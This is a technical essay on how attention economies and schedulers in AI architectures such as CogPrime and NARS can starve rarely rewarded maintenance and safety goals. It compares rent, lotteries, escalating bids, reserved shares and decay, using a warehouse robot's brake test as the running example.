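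For the second variant, they argue that AVDIFF is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs. Because the variant has a random element, AVDIFF would fall on average and not at every step. Rent with welfare lowers it, as do wages with the surplus tax, and spreading keeps it roughly level. The economy should therefore approach a state in which no item makes a profit or a loss. The argument is plausible, but it is only an outline. Ikle’ and colleagues deferred the details to a later publication, and in 2014 Goertzel and colleagues still left them out.

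### Tests with patterns of pixels

The published experiments treat the economy as a memory. Ikle' and colleagues compared it with Hopfield networks, and also found that networks with more links could store more patterns. They noted that a pattern in a typical Hopfield experiment involves 20 to 50 per cent of the network, but expected the memories of a working OpenCog system to be one or two orders of magnitude smaller.

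Goertzel and colleagues then tested whether "key nodes", extra items that can each stand for a whole stored pattern, would help. The patterns were pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, with one item for each pixel and links between 30 per cent of the possible pairs. Before storing each new picture, the system dropped 1 per cent of its links. The researchers then checked the pictures from newest to oldest, stopping at the first failure. They counted a picture as stored if the network could recover it from every version that differed by a single pixel.

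| Key nodes | Average number of patterns stored |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 26.0 |

Ten key nodes raised the average by 15 per cent, but one made no real difference. The improvement is modest, and Goertzel and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

Another of their experiments is slightly more relevant to the problem of a stuck focus. They combined the economy with a learning method, developed by Shun-ichi Amari, that adjusts the strength of the links, and gave the network noisy patterns of 16 to 400 items to recover. The combination made smaller errors than the economy alone in every trial except one with few items and little noise. Goertzel and colleagues think that methods of this kind could greatly improve the system's ability to shift its attention from current preoccupations to desired ones. They didn't try the combination on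 large networks because it required too much computation.

Like the earlier trials, these experiments test memory, not fairness among goals. A test of fairness would need several goals with work to do and a record of how much currency each one held over time.

iCog Labs' port of the attention code to MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, might make such a test possible. It includes tests of individual components, such as the one that creates links between items. It also has an experiment that loads data from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and ConceptNet, a network of common-sense facts. iCog Labs explains how to run the experiment but reports no results.

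Hyperon's developers now also have a working agent, OmegaClaw, which Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as the project's first product that the average person can simply chat with. It is written partly in MeTTa and uses Hyperon's network of items as its long-term and working memory. An agent that has to divide its time between several users' requests would be a better subject for a study of competing goals than a grid of pixels.

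### Charging for space, and taxing the losers

Rent can depend on the storage a program occupies instead of its wealth, as Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*. A "landlord" program auctions blocks of memory, and all tenants pay the same price per unit, set by the highest losing bid. They pay in advance, and the landlord evicts any tenant that cannot pay. If no single request may exceed 1 per cent of the memory, at least 99 per cent of it should be in use.

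This rent is meant to clear out programs that nobody needs. It works even on a ring of useless programs that refer only to one another and run on several companies' machines. Other methods may have to gather the whole ring on one machine to recognise it as rubbish, which is a problem if the companies do not trust each other. Under Drexler and Miller's scheme, the ring has no outside income, so it runs out of money and the landlords evict it. But the scheme is not designed to limit wealth, and a program with 85 units of currency pays the same for a block as a program with 5.

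Designers of classifier systems used taxes for a similar purpose. Some imposed a small "life tax" on every rule each cycle, so that rules that never acted lost strength and eventually disappeared. Some added a "bid tax" on every rule that bid, whether or not it won. This tax weakened overgeneral rules most, because they bid in so many situations. In ZCS, the simpler of Stewart Wilson's two systems, the tax falls on rules that matched the current situation but recommended a different action from the one the system chose. At a rate of 10 per cent, a rule that loses ten times in a row keeps about 35 per cent of its strength. This tax strengthens the current winner's position because it weakens only the losers.

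*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) suggests a similar economy for groups of AI models that work together. Each member would sometimes earn currency from its environment and regularly owe rent, taxes and other bills. This is an idea for future research, and the paper's experiments involved no such payments.

### How a useful goal goes bankrupt

A rent that removes useless items can also remove useful ones that the agent seldom needs. Suppose the robot uses a goal, such as testing an emergency brake, once in 1,000 cycles. The goal earns 50 units per use and pays a fixed rent of 0.1 units a cycle. Over 1,000 cycles it pays 100 units and earns 50. If it starts with 25 units, it goes bankrupt after 250 cycles, 750 cycles before its first use.

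Higher wages alone would not save the goal. At 120 units per use, it would make a profit of 20 units every 1,000 cycles, but it would still run out of money after 250 cycles. It also needs a reserve of 100 units to last until the first payment.

*The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (2018) describes a design in which the same thing can happen to working code. Each thread, or line of computation, starts with a limited stock of resources and uses some with every instruction it executes. The system gives more resources to a thread that detects a pattern and discards one that runs out, whatever stage it has reached. It can even discard a small program that computes its function correctly, because it never got to measure how many resources the program needs to run.

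Under the rent that Ikle’ and colleagues devised, the brake goal would survive, because its rent would shrink as its balance fell and reach zero when the balance was a twentieth of the highest holding. Welfare in their second variant could also cover its losses. But under either scheme, the goal might still have too little currency to enter the focus when the test was due.

Drexler and Miller foresaw the problem. They noted that a program with plans for dealing with the next asteroid impact may be extremely valuable even though nobody has ever used it. They proposed that programs that might need it pay it a retainer. In the robot, the delivery and mapping goals both depend on working brakes, so each could pay the brake goal 0.05 units a cycle, which would exactly cover its rent.

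But each of them would do better to let the other pay the retainer. Drexler and Miller turned the retainer into an investment. Whoever uses the program pays a surcharge, which the program divides among those who paid earlier retainers, in proportion to their contributions. The less often anyone uses the program, the larger the surcharge has to be. For the brake goal it would be at least 100 units per use, twice what the goal earns.

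They also suggested a form of insurance, in which copies of the same program share their cash reserves. For example, 20 robots might take turns testing their emergency brakes, with one test every 50 cycles, and their brake goals might each put 25 units into a common fund. The fund pays 100 units in rent every 50 cycles. If each test earns 120 units, the fund grows, and no robot loses its brake goal while waiting for its turn. If each test earns 50, the fund is empty after 500 cycles, and all 20 goals go bankrupt together.

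## Why do maintenance and safety goals go unserved?

A goal can keep up its rent and still get no attention for thousands of cycles. This starvation tends to affect maintenance and safety goals because of how an attention economy measures urgency and rewards success.

### Urgency, wages and delay

CogPrime ties the urgency of each top-level goal to a measured quantity, called a demand, and gives the goal zero short-term importance while the demand is within its target range. This works for a goal like seeking novelty, where responding late does little harm, but it works badly for maintaining brakes. If the demand behind the warehouse robot's brake goal is "the brakes work", the measurement stays in range until they fail, so the goal has no short-term importance on any of the days when a test could have helped.

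A designer can avoid this by using a different measure of demand, such as the number of cycles since the last brake test. If the target is at most 1,000, the goal becomes urgent on cycle 1,001, whatever condition the brakes are in. But the designer has to know how often brakes need testing, and an urgent goal still has to compete with others for attention.

Wages are a harder problem. The delivery goal earns a wage when a parcel arrives, an event the system can record, but the brake goal succeeds when the robot does not hit anything. Suppose one brake test in 1,000 finds a fault, and each fault would have caused a crash costing 5,000 units. The tests are worth 5 units each on average, but 999 of them produce nothing the system could pay for. Greasing the wheel bearings is even harder to reward, because it removes the fault before anyone can find it.

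To pay for prevention, the system has to estimate what would have happened without it. An operator with 40 robots could grease the bearings of 20 and leave the rest alone. If the neglected robots had five breakdowns in a year and the greased ones had one, greasing prevented about four, and the system could share out the cost of four breakdowns as wages. But the estimate rests on only six breakdowns, and the operator had to let most of them happen to get it. A fixed fee for each test is simpler, although it also pays for tests that nobody needs.

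The benefit of maintenance also comes late. If the robot values a reward 1 per cent less for every cycle of delay, avoiding a 1,000-unit crash 1,000 cycles from now is worth 0.04 units today, while a parcel that will earn 11 units in 20 cycles is worth 9 units. Goertzel and colleagues see no easy solution to a similar conflict in an agent that tries to please a teacher called Bob by building surprising things. Studying basic skills might let the agent surprise Bob much more in the medium term, but would hardly surprise him in the short run because he already knows the basics.

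They do suggest splitting a demand into separate top-level goals with different time scales, such as current health and long-term health. The long-term goal would then receive its own income from the central bank. But CogPrime typically measures a goal's satisfaction as an average over some period, and if that period lies in the past, lengthening it makes a recent failure harder to see. For example, brakes that worked for 1,000 days and failed today would still average 99.9 per cent.

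### Top-level goals that are too hard

An agent may also neglect a goal that is urgent but difficult. Goertzel and colleagues warn that if some top-level goals prove easier to achieve than others, the system may decide not to pursue the harder ones, which they call the implicit destruction of a top-level goal. The goal stays on the list, often with maximum long-term importance, so a designer who inspects the list will find nothing missing.

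CogPrime is likely to neglect maintenance and safety goals because it weighs a procedure's estimated effort against its probability of success when choosing what to run. Suppose the robot ranks procedures by currency × probability ÷ effort. Delivering a parcel works 90 per cent of the time and takes 2 units of effort, while tracing an intermittent brake fault works 5 per cent of the time and takes 10. Per unit of currency, the delivery scores 0.45 and the fault-tracing scores 0.005, so the brake goal would need more than 90 times as much currency as the delivery goal to come first. Once the robot stops trying to trace the fault, it also stops collecting evidence that might raise the 5 per cent estimate.

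Goertzel and colleagues expect that suitable parameter settings can reduce the problem, but do not say which ones. One candidate is the formula that averages the satisfaction of all the top-level goals into a single score, which they call pleasure. They leave the type of average open and note that different choices could give systems different "personalities".

Suppose parcel delivery is 80 per cent satisfied and brake safety 20 per cent, and the same effort could raise either delivery to 100 or brake safety to 30. An ordinary average is higher if the robot improves delivery (60, against 55 for brake safety). A harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values, is higher if it improves brake safety (44, against 33 for delivery). Using the harmonic mean would help only if the robot chose its actions by their effect on the combined score. It could also lead the robot to devote its effort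 to a goal that it cannot realistically achieve.

### Outbid or blocked?

A goal may wait a long time because it has too little currency to outbid its rivals, in which case more currency would help. But a goal with plenty of currency can also wait because a goal with less currency is holding something it needs. The time since last service can be the same in both cases, so an operator also has to check the goal's balance.

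The best-known case of blocking comes from Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed on 4 July 1997. The trouble began a few days into the mission, as Jones (1997) recounts in *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*: the spacecraft's computer kept resetting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, set out the cause that December. According to Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, a single processor ran all the tasks in strict order of priority. A bus scheduler, near the top of the order, set up the exchange of data with the instruments eight times a second. A distribution task, third from the top, passed on the results. A task that handled weather data ranked much lower. The failure went as follows:

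1. The weather task took a lock on a list that the distribution task also needed.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task started, tried to take the lock and had to wait.
4. More medium-priority tasks ran, so the weather task still could not finish.
5. The bus scheduler started its next round, found that the distribution task had not finished, and declared an error that reset the computer.

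Engineers call this priority inversion, because the medium-priority tasks in effect held up a task that outranked them. Raising the distribution task's priority would not have helped, because it already outranked every task delaying it.

Some later accounts, such as NIT Trichy's *The case of Mysterious System Resets on Mars Pathfinder*, attribute the resets to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when an expected signal does not arrive in time. Reeves describes a software check that served much the same purpose. Every eighth of a second, the bus scheduler and the distribution task each checked that the other had finished. The check caught the fault because it tested whether the work was done by a deadline, which a task's priority does not indicate. The resets did not destroy data already collected, but each one postponed the rest of that day's activities to the next day.

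The check did not reveal the cause, so the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in the laboratory, using a logging tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, as Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion*, and fixed it by switching on priority inheritance. Under this rule, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for it. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the method to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Raj Rajkumar and John Lehoczky. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had left priority inheritance off by default in that part of the software to save time.

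The engineers had seen the fault before landing, but they could not reproduce it and ranked it below their work on entry and landing. Fixing it was therefore a maintenance task that lost out to more urgent work. Reeves defends the decision by arguing that the team knew the spacecraft could recover from a reset. That seems fair, since the reset was a safeguard that did not have to compete with anything.

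The warehouse robot could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the brake goal has 60 units, the delivery goal 35 and the mapping goal 5, and mapping has locked the wheels to take a photograph. The brake test needs the wheels, so it has to wait. Route planning, which serves the delivery goal, doesn't need them and outranks the photograph, so under strict priority the photograph never gets finished. If the brake goal lends its 60 units to mapping, mapping has 65 and can finish the photograph and release the wheels. In CogPrime, the brake goal might do this by creating a subgoal to free the wheels and issuing a promise to it, provided the agent has worked out what is blocking the test.

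### A lottery in place of a ranking

Lending does nothing for a goal that its rivals are outbidding. Suppose that the delivery goal now has 85 units, mapping 8, the battery goal 5 and the brake goal 2. Under strict priority, the richest goal with work to do always runs, so if there is always another parcel, the brake test never runs. (In a warehouse that closes at night it would run then, which may be enough.)

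In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) replaced the ranking with a random draw. Each program holds tickets, and for each slice of processor time the scheduler draws one ticket and runs the program that holds it. To find the winner, the scheduler can go down the list of programs, adding up their tickets until the total exceeds the number drawn. If the robot's four goals used their currency as tickets, numbered from 0 to 99, any number from 0 to 84 would select delivery, 85 to 92 mapping, 93 to 97 the battery goal, and 98 or 99 the brake goal.

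A goal with a share p of the tickets waits 1 ÷ p cycles on average, and its chance of getting no service in n cycles is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of tickets | Average wait in cycles | Chance of no service in 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 2% | 50 | 13% |
| 4.5% | 22 | 1% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% |

The average wait is a poor guide to safety when the designer cares about the longest one. With 2 per cent of the tickets, the brake goal runs every 50 cycles on average, but it has a 13 per cent chance of not running at all in 100 cycles, and about one wait in 57 lasts longer than 200 cycles. To cut that 13 per cent chance to 1 per cent, the goal needs 4.5 per cent of the tickets, more than twice its current share.

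*Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1995) achieves the same shares without randomness, so waiting times vary much less. Each program has a stride, which is inversely proportional to its tickets, and a running total called its pass. The scheduler always runs the program with the lowest pass, then adds that program's stride to it. A program with half as many tickets has twice the stride, so it runs half as often. With this method, the brake goal would run about once every 50 cycles, and long gaps would not occur unless the shares changed.

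Another rule in lottery scheduling gives short checks some help. If a program uses only a fraction f of its time slice, the scheduler multiplies its tickets by 1 ÷ f until it next wins. If a brake test takes a fifth of a cycle, the goal's 2 tickets count as 10 out of 108 in the following draws. Its chance of winning each draw rises to about 9 per cent, while its share of the processor's time stays at about 2 per cent.

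Unlike CogPrime's currency, lottery tickets are not used up when a program runs. If the brake goal's currency also served as its tickets, spending both units on a test would leave it with no tickets for the next draw, and a test that found nothing might not earn it any more. A designer who wants the protection of a lottery would have to issue tickets separately from the currency that goals spend. Waldspurger and Weihl found that their prototype lottery scheduler for the Mach operating system took about as much processing as the standard scheduler.

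A lottery also reduces blocking. When mapping holds the wheels with 5 tickets against delivery's 35, mapping's chance of running in any cycle is 5 in 40, or 12.5 per cent. If the brake goal is waiting for the wheels and transfers its 60 tickets to mapping, that chance rises to 65 per cent. Several waiting goals could combine their tickets this way, whereas under priority inheritance only the highest waiting priority counts.

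### Raising the priority of a goal that waits

Ageing raises an item's priority the longer it waits. If the brake goal starts at 5 and gains 0.5 a cycle, it draws level with a rival fixed at 50 after 90 cycles, and then overtakes it. If it drops back to 5 after running, it runs about once every 91 cycles, which gives it about 1.1 per cent of the attention. With a gain of 1 a cycle, it would draw level after 45 cycles.

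The guarantee depends on the rival's level staying fixed. A rival fixed at 5,000 would delay the brake goal for 9,990 cycles, and one that also gained 0.5 a cycle would block it forever. Without a limit on rich goals, ageing therefore gives little protection against a monopoly.

The processor auction in Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* includes such a limit because a program needs processor time to raise its bid. If the price stays above its current bid, the program never runs and so can't detect that it should bid more. Drexler and Miller compare this to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

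Their solution is to let bids rise automatically. A program places an opening bid on an "escalator", which raises it at a fixed rate:

current bid = opening bid + rate × time since the bid

The highest bidder gets the next time slice and pays the second-highest bid. The auction offers several escalators, which raise bids at different rates, and a rule caps the opening bid. If the cap is 50 and the fastest escalator rises by 0.5 a cycle, a bid that starts at zero on that escalator passes 50 after 100 cycles. From then on, no new bid can start above it or overtake it, so it waits only for bids that are already higher. With four goals and one bid each, at most three bids can be higher, so the goal runs within about 103 cycles.

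Other features of the auction also suit maintenance. An opening bid can be negative, so after a successful test, the brake-test goal could re-enter at −450 and would not run again for at least 900 cycles. A bid on a slow escalator tends to win when the price of processor time is low, so the robot would do its routine checks in quiet periods, when they interfere less with deliveries.

But a rising bid helps only if the goal can pay. If the brake goal's bid rises to 50 and wins at a price of 48 when its account holds 5 units, the auction house removes the bid without running the goal. It then enters a new bid of 5 units on a stationary escalator, where the bid never rises, so the goal will not run until the price falls to 5. Drexler and Miller designed the auction to protect programs with enough money, and by default a program that requests a service from another pays the running costs. The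 delivery goal could therefore pay for brake tests, if something made it request them. For a goal that earns no wages, it is safer to raise its priority as it waits than to raise a price it will have to pay.

### A share that rivals cannot buy

A goal with a reserved share of attention doesn't have to compete unless it needs more than that share. Real-time engineers have long needed such reservations, because some computations are useless if they finish late. In *Integrating multimedia applications in hard real-time systems*, Abeni and Buttazzo (1998) considered computers that run such tasks alongside multimedia programs, which can tolerate some delay. Their reservation method, the constant bandwidth server, earned them TCRTS's *2021 RTSS Influential Paper Award* (2021) and is now part of Linux.

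The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* explains how it works. Each task has a budget of processor time and a period. For the robot, we can give the brake goal a budget of 5 cycles in every 100:

1. When the goal first has work to do, the scheduler gives it a budget of 5 cycles and a deadline 100 cycles ahead.
2. The scheduler always runs the goal with the earliest deadline among those that are ready and have budget left.
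3. Each cycle that the goal runs comes off its budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the goal has to stop until its deadline. It then gets 5 more cycles, and the deadline moves back by 100.

The scheduler has an extra rule for a goal that wakes after a pause with part of its budget unused. Suppose the brake goal wakes with 4 cycles left and its deadline 20 cycles away. Using those cycles before the deadline would take 20 per cent of the processor, four times the goal's share. The scheduler instead gives it a fresh budget of 5 cycles and a new deadline 100 cycles away.

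These rules guarantee every share only if the shares total no more than 100 per cent of the processor, so the system also has to refuse requests that would exceed that limit. If delivery has a reserved share of 60 per cent, mapping 20, the battery goal 10 and the brake goal 5, the total is 95. The system can then reserve only 5 per cent, or nothing, for a new goal with a request for 10.

Under this scheme, a brake goal with a 5 per cent share finishes a 20-cycle test within 400 cycles, however much currency the delivery goal has. The protection comes from limits on the other goals. Abeni (2004), in *Resource Reservation in Dynamic Real-Time Systems*, emphasises that no task can exceed its set share, whatever it requests. Reserving 5 per cent for the brake goal therefore means that the delivery goal can be guaranteed at most 95 per cent.

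### Does a reserve waste attention?

One objection to reserving 5 per cent of cycles for the brake goal is that brakes are usually fine. The share sets aside 50 of every 1,000 cycles. If a test takes 5 cycles and is due once every 1,000, the other 45 would be idle while parcels waited.

In Linux, high-priority tasks that ran for a long time could keep ordinary tasks from getting processor time. An older safeguard prevented this by holding the high-priority tasks back. Zijlstra and Bristot de Oliveira, who developed a replacement, complained that the older safeguard did this even when no ordinary task was waiting.

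A system can avoid wasting a reserved share by lending the unused part to other tasks and taking it back later. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example with two tasks, each entitled to 4 units of time in every 8. The first task runs from time 0 to time 2 and then stops, with 2 units unspent. The second task starts at time 2 and has spent 2 units by time 4. The scheduler then begins to lend it the first task's share, by charging it only half a unit for each unit it runs, so its remaining 2 units last until time 8. The second task has then run for 6 units on a budget of 4, and the processor has never been idle.

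The scheduler can't lend the share as soon as the first task stops at time 2, because that task might wake up at time 3 and be entitled to its 2 units before the deadline at time 8. The scheduler works out the earliest safe moment as:

deadline − (unspent budget × period ÷ full budget) = 8 − (2 × 8 ÷ 4) = 4

From then on, a task that wakes up would need more than its share to meet the old deadline, so it would get a fresh budget and a later deadline anyway. Lending out its old share therefore no longer breaks any guarantee.

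This answers the objection in principle, but Linux developers needed several attempts to get the details right. Slides from the 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference list some earlier remedies. One option switched the old safeguard off when no task was starving. Another, a monitoring program called stalld, boosted tasks that had waited longer than a set time. A robot could use a similar monitor as a backstop, since the monitor needs only a clock and a list of goals.

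Zijlstra and Bristot de Oliveira's replacement reserved time for ordinary tasks through a "deadline server". The first version boosted those tasks whether or not they were in danger of starving, which had some odd effects. Bristot de Oliveira (2024), in *sched/deadline*, let the server delay this boost, a change that Linux adopted in July 2024. A year later, Chang (2025), in *sched/deadline*, fixed a fault that could make the server starve high-priority tasks.

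Given this record, a designer might sometimes prefer to accept the waste. The brake goal needs only 0.5 per cent of the robot's time. Reserving 1 cycle in every 100, with no lending, would waste another 0.5 per cent but leave much less code to go wrong. However, a 5-cycle test could then take up to 500 cycles to finish, instead of 100.

A reserve also protects only the tasks it covers. Linux's deadline server covered ordinary tasks but not those running under sched_ext, a newer feature that lets users supply their own scheduling rules. The old safeguard had given these tasks some protection, and without it long-running high-priority tasks could starve them. After several users reported the problem, *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks* (2025) proposed a second server. The robot would have the same gap if its designer reserved time only for the brake test and the agent later worked out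 that it also had to clean the brake sensor. Cleaning the sensor would compete with parcel delivery for attention unless it shared the brake test's reserve.

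## What does decay do to a goal that has to wait?

A goal may lose importance while it waits for attention. Designers often build in decay, an automatic loss of importance over time when nothing renews the goal, because many of an agent's goals go stale. For example, a customer cancels a parcel, or a spill that a robot was avoiding dries up. Checking whether every goal still matters would use a lot of the processing time that the system is meant to save. With decay, goals that nothing renews sink to the bottom of the list, and the system can clear space by deleting the goals there.

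Decay is often exponential, meaning importance falls by the same percentage every cycle. At 1 per cent a cycle, a goal's importance after t cycles is its starting importance × 0.99ᵗ, so it halves every 69 cycles. A goal that starts at 50 falls below a cut-off of 10 after about 160 cycles. To stay above the cut-off, it needs a reminder, an event that restores its importance to 50, at least that often.

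| Decay per cycle | Cycles to halve | Cycles to fall from 50 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 |
| 1% | 69 | 160 |
| 5% | 14 | 31 |

Raising a goal's starting importance helps less than slowing its decay. If importance decays by 1 per cent a cycle, a goal that starts at 100 instead of 50 stays above the cut-off for only 69 more cycles. If the warehouse robot's brake test is due every 1,000 cycles, its importance will have fallen from 50 to about 0.002 by the time it is due. With a decay of 0.1 per cent a cycle, it would be about 18, which is still above the cut-off.

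Decay at the same rate does not by itself change the order of the goals, since they all lose the same percentage. The brake goal falls behind the delivery goal because each new parcel renews the delivery goal, while nothing renews the brake goal. Ageing instead raises a goal's priority as it waits. This suits a brake test, which becomes more urgent the longer the robot puts it off, whereas decay suits a worker's request to move out of the way, which is useless two minutes later.

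### Priority, durability and quality in NARS

One rate of decay can hardly suit both a brake test and a passing request, so a designer may want to set the rate for each item. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed the reasoning system NARS on the assumption that it would always be short of knowledge, time and memory. Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020), in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, describe how it gives each task a budget of three numbers:

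- priority governs how much processing the task gets now, relative to other tasks;
- durability governs how slowly the priority falls;
- quality sets the level that the priority falls towards.

Decay multiplies a task's priority by its durability once every fixed period. A priority of 0.8 with a durability of 0.9 drops to 0.72 after one period and 0.65 after two. The priority stops falling at a floor equal to the task's quality times a system-wide setting. If the setting is 0.1, the floor for a task with the top quality of 1 is 0.1. The example task would reach that floor in about 20 periods, or about 207 if its durability were 0.99.

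NARS keeps its tasks in "bags", stores of limited size, and draws from them at random with a probability roughly proportional to priority. This resembles lottery scheduling and is done for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues argue that a strict ranking would often starve low-priority items, even when the priorities rest on little evidence. In a bag whose priorities add up to 40, a task with the minimum priority of 0.1 comes up about once in 400 draws.

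NARS lowers a task's priority only when it puts the task back after working on it, so a task keeps its priority while it waits. Lowering every priority in every cycle would take too much computation. Because low-priority tasks are selected less often, NARS compensates by lowering their priority more each time.

A waiting task is in greater danger when the bag is full. If a new item arrives then, NARS deletes the item with the lowest priority, and Wang and colleagues mention no exemption for items at their floor. If a brake test has a priority of 0.1 and every other task has 0.2 or more, the next arrival pushes out the brake test, even if the test has the highest possible quality. Hammer and Lofthouse describe a version of NARS with a fixed-size queue and the same deletion rule. This version selects the highest-priority items, so a low-ranked task no longer has even an occasional chance of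 being selected.

In his course notes, *Memory and Control*, Wang distinguishes relative forgetting, in which an item loses priority, from absolute forgetting, in which the system loses the item itself. He observes in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his online book, that some deleted goals appear again later, so even absolute forgetting may be temporary. If the system derives a task that is already in the bag, it merges the two and raises the priority, so that 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.55. Any goal that the system still has reasons to derive therefore gets automatic reminders. But the system may have no reason to derive a goal that the designer entered once, such as testing the brakes.

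Wang counts forgetting as a strength. In *NARS*, from the same book, he argues that the system can never get trapped by a task that turns out to need too many resources to finish, because the task will lose the competition for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NARS therefore cannot guarantee to meet every deadline. That tradeoff is sensible for open-ended reasoning, but less so for a task with a deadline, such as a brake test.

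### How people return to a suspended goal

Many earlier models of human problem-solving stored goals in a stack, like a pile of plates, from which the most recent goal always came off first and nothing got lost. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people remember goals with the same fallible memory they use for everything else. They built their model in ACT-R, a theory of cognition that researchers can run as a computer program, and calculated a goal's activation as:

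activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time since the goal first arose. The most active goal directs behaviour.

A person can strengthen a goal by repeatedly calling it to mind, about ten times a second in the model. Suppose someone does this 20 times in 2 seconds and then turns to something else. Thirty seconds later, the goal's activation has fallen from 2.65 to 1.26, while a new goal just strengthened in the same way stands at 2.65. Unlike exponential decay, this decay slows as the goal ages. The ratio n ÷ √T halves between 2 and 8 seconds, then takes until 32 seconds to halve again.

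The old goal cannot regain control unless something adds about 1.39 to its activation. In the model, only a cue can do this, meaning an object or thought that the person associates with the goal. The person must notice the cue before setting the goal aside, to form the association, and again when it is time to resume.

A goal that is strengthened too much will get in the way of later ones after the person has finished with it. Altmann and Trafton therefore regard decay as useful, because it makes people reconsider from time to time what they are doing instead of persisting with an old goal.

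Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from peg to peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To free a large disc, the player has to suspend the goal of moving it and move the smaller ones first. The simulation accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the time people took over each move with four discs, and 95 per cent with five. When the researchers switched off its ability to retrieve suspended goals, the five-disc figure fell to 52 per cent. They then kept the original settings and predicted how many moves people would make, including mistakes.

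| Discs | Shortest solution | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

The match on timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an earlier model with a perfect stack fitted the times equally well. But that model never makes a mistake, so the move counts favour a fallible memory. The predicted move counts are close to the observed ones, but the comparison rests on only two averages.

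In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues had seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory plan tank missions on a computer while thinking aloud. In each of three 20-minute sessions, the computer interrupted them ten times with a different task, which lasted about 30 seconds. Eight people got a warning 8 seconds before each interruption, and nine got none.

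People who were warned prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, for instance by saying what they would do when they came back, while the others prepared for 3.1. The warned group also resumed faster in the first session, but not significantly faster in the second or third, because the other group had improved with practice. A few seconds of preparation seem to help people who are new to a task, although the groups were small. Trafton and colleagues did not vary the cues, so the experiment did not test whether cues are needed.

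Hodgetts and Jones (2006) studied a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that people took longer to resume a goal the longer they had left it, as the model predicts. People also took longer after complex interruptions than after simple ones, so elapsed time may not explain the whole delay. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to intentions that people must carry out later.

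Altmann and Trafton's theory is also relevant to attention economies with a fixed total of currency. An earlier model by Byrne and Bovair explained why people leave their card in a cash machine. Once they have the cash, the main goal is complete and no longer cues the last step. Total activation in that model is fixed, so a finished goal loses activation only when something else gains it. Altmann and Trafton object that people with less on their minds should then make more of these mistakes. They conclude that finished goals must also decay by themselves. In CogPrime, rent does a similar job.

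### Reminders that do not depend on the goal

Li and Laird (2013), in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, addressed forgotten goals in a simulated robot that delivers objects between rooms. The robot runs on Soar, a general software architecture for intelligent agents. Soar removes unused items from its small working memory but keeps permanent copies in long-term memory. The robot can recognise a chance to act on a goal only while the goal is in working memory. Once Soar removes the goal, the robot has to retrieve it, but only the goal itself could have prompted the robot to do so.

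Li and Laird solved this with triggers not tied to any particular goal. Whenever the robot enters a room, or at fixed intervals such as every 400 motor commands, it either rehearses its goals to keep them active or retrieves those that have become inactive.

The method only works for lists up to a certain length, because the robot goes through the whole list each time. If the list is too long, the first goal drops out again before the robot has retrieved the last. Li and Laird fitted a curve to their results, which gives a limit of about 1,490 deliveries when the decay rate is 0.5 and about 38 when it is 0.9. (The rate is an exponent in the activation formula, not a percentage per cycle.) The warehouse robot, with only four goals, would be well below both limits.

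### What CogPrime deletes

In CogPrime, Goertzel and colleagues use a program that frees memory by removing the items with the lowest long-term importance. The program should also remove items that the system could easily derive again. If the system has stored that dogs are animals and that animals are cute, it does not need to store that dogs are cute. The program should remove such an item only if its short-term importance is low and the items needed to rebuild it have at least as much long-term importance.

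Whether a rarely used item survives depends on how the system measures long-term importance. It could use the item's average usefulness, or the probability that the item will be highly useful at some point. Suppose a map of a busy aisle is worth 0.1 units in every cycle, and an emergency braking procedure is worth 50 units once in 1,000 cycles. The braking procedure averages only 0.05 units per cycle, so a system that uses average usefulness would delete it before the map. A system that uses the probability of a large benefit would delete the map first, because the map scores close to 0 and the braking procedure close to 1. Goertzel and colleagues define both measures but report that OpenCog's code used a single long-term value, and that this had caused no problems so far.

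Top-level goals escape deletion because they can all keep maximum long-term importance. The book compares losing them to suicide, which is half a joke but has a practical basis. If the system deleted a top-level goal, any subgoal that served only that goal would lose its funding, and there might be no parent goal from which to derive the deleted goal again.

This protection does not give a goal any attention. CogPrime has a rule for programs: any MindAgent whose long-term importance is above a minimum runs at least once every N cycles. A designer could extend this rule to the top-level goals, which would in effect give each a reserved share.

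### The cost of an exemption

A goal exempt from decay also persists after it has stopped being useful. Suppose an operator gives the robot a protected goal of staying out of aisle 7 while builders repair the floor. The builders finish in a week, but a year later the robot is still avoiding the aisle. With decay, the goal would have faded once nobody renewed it, but it might have faded on the third day, before the repair was finished.

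Protected goals also take up space until someone removes them. If a store holds 100 items and operators add five protected goals a month without removing any, these goals will fill it in 20 months. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Attention and Control*, another chapter of the CogPrime book, an immature system cannot change its own top-level goals, so people would have to remove the obsolete ones.

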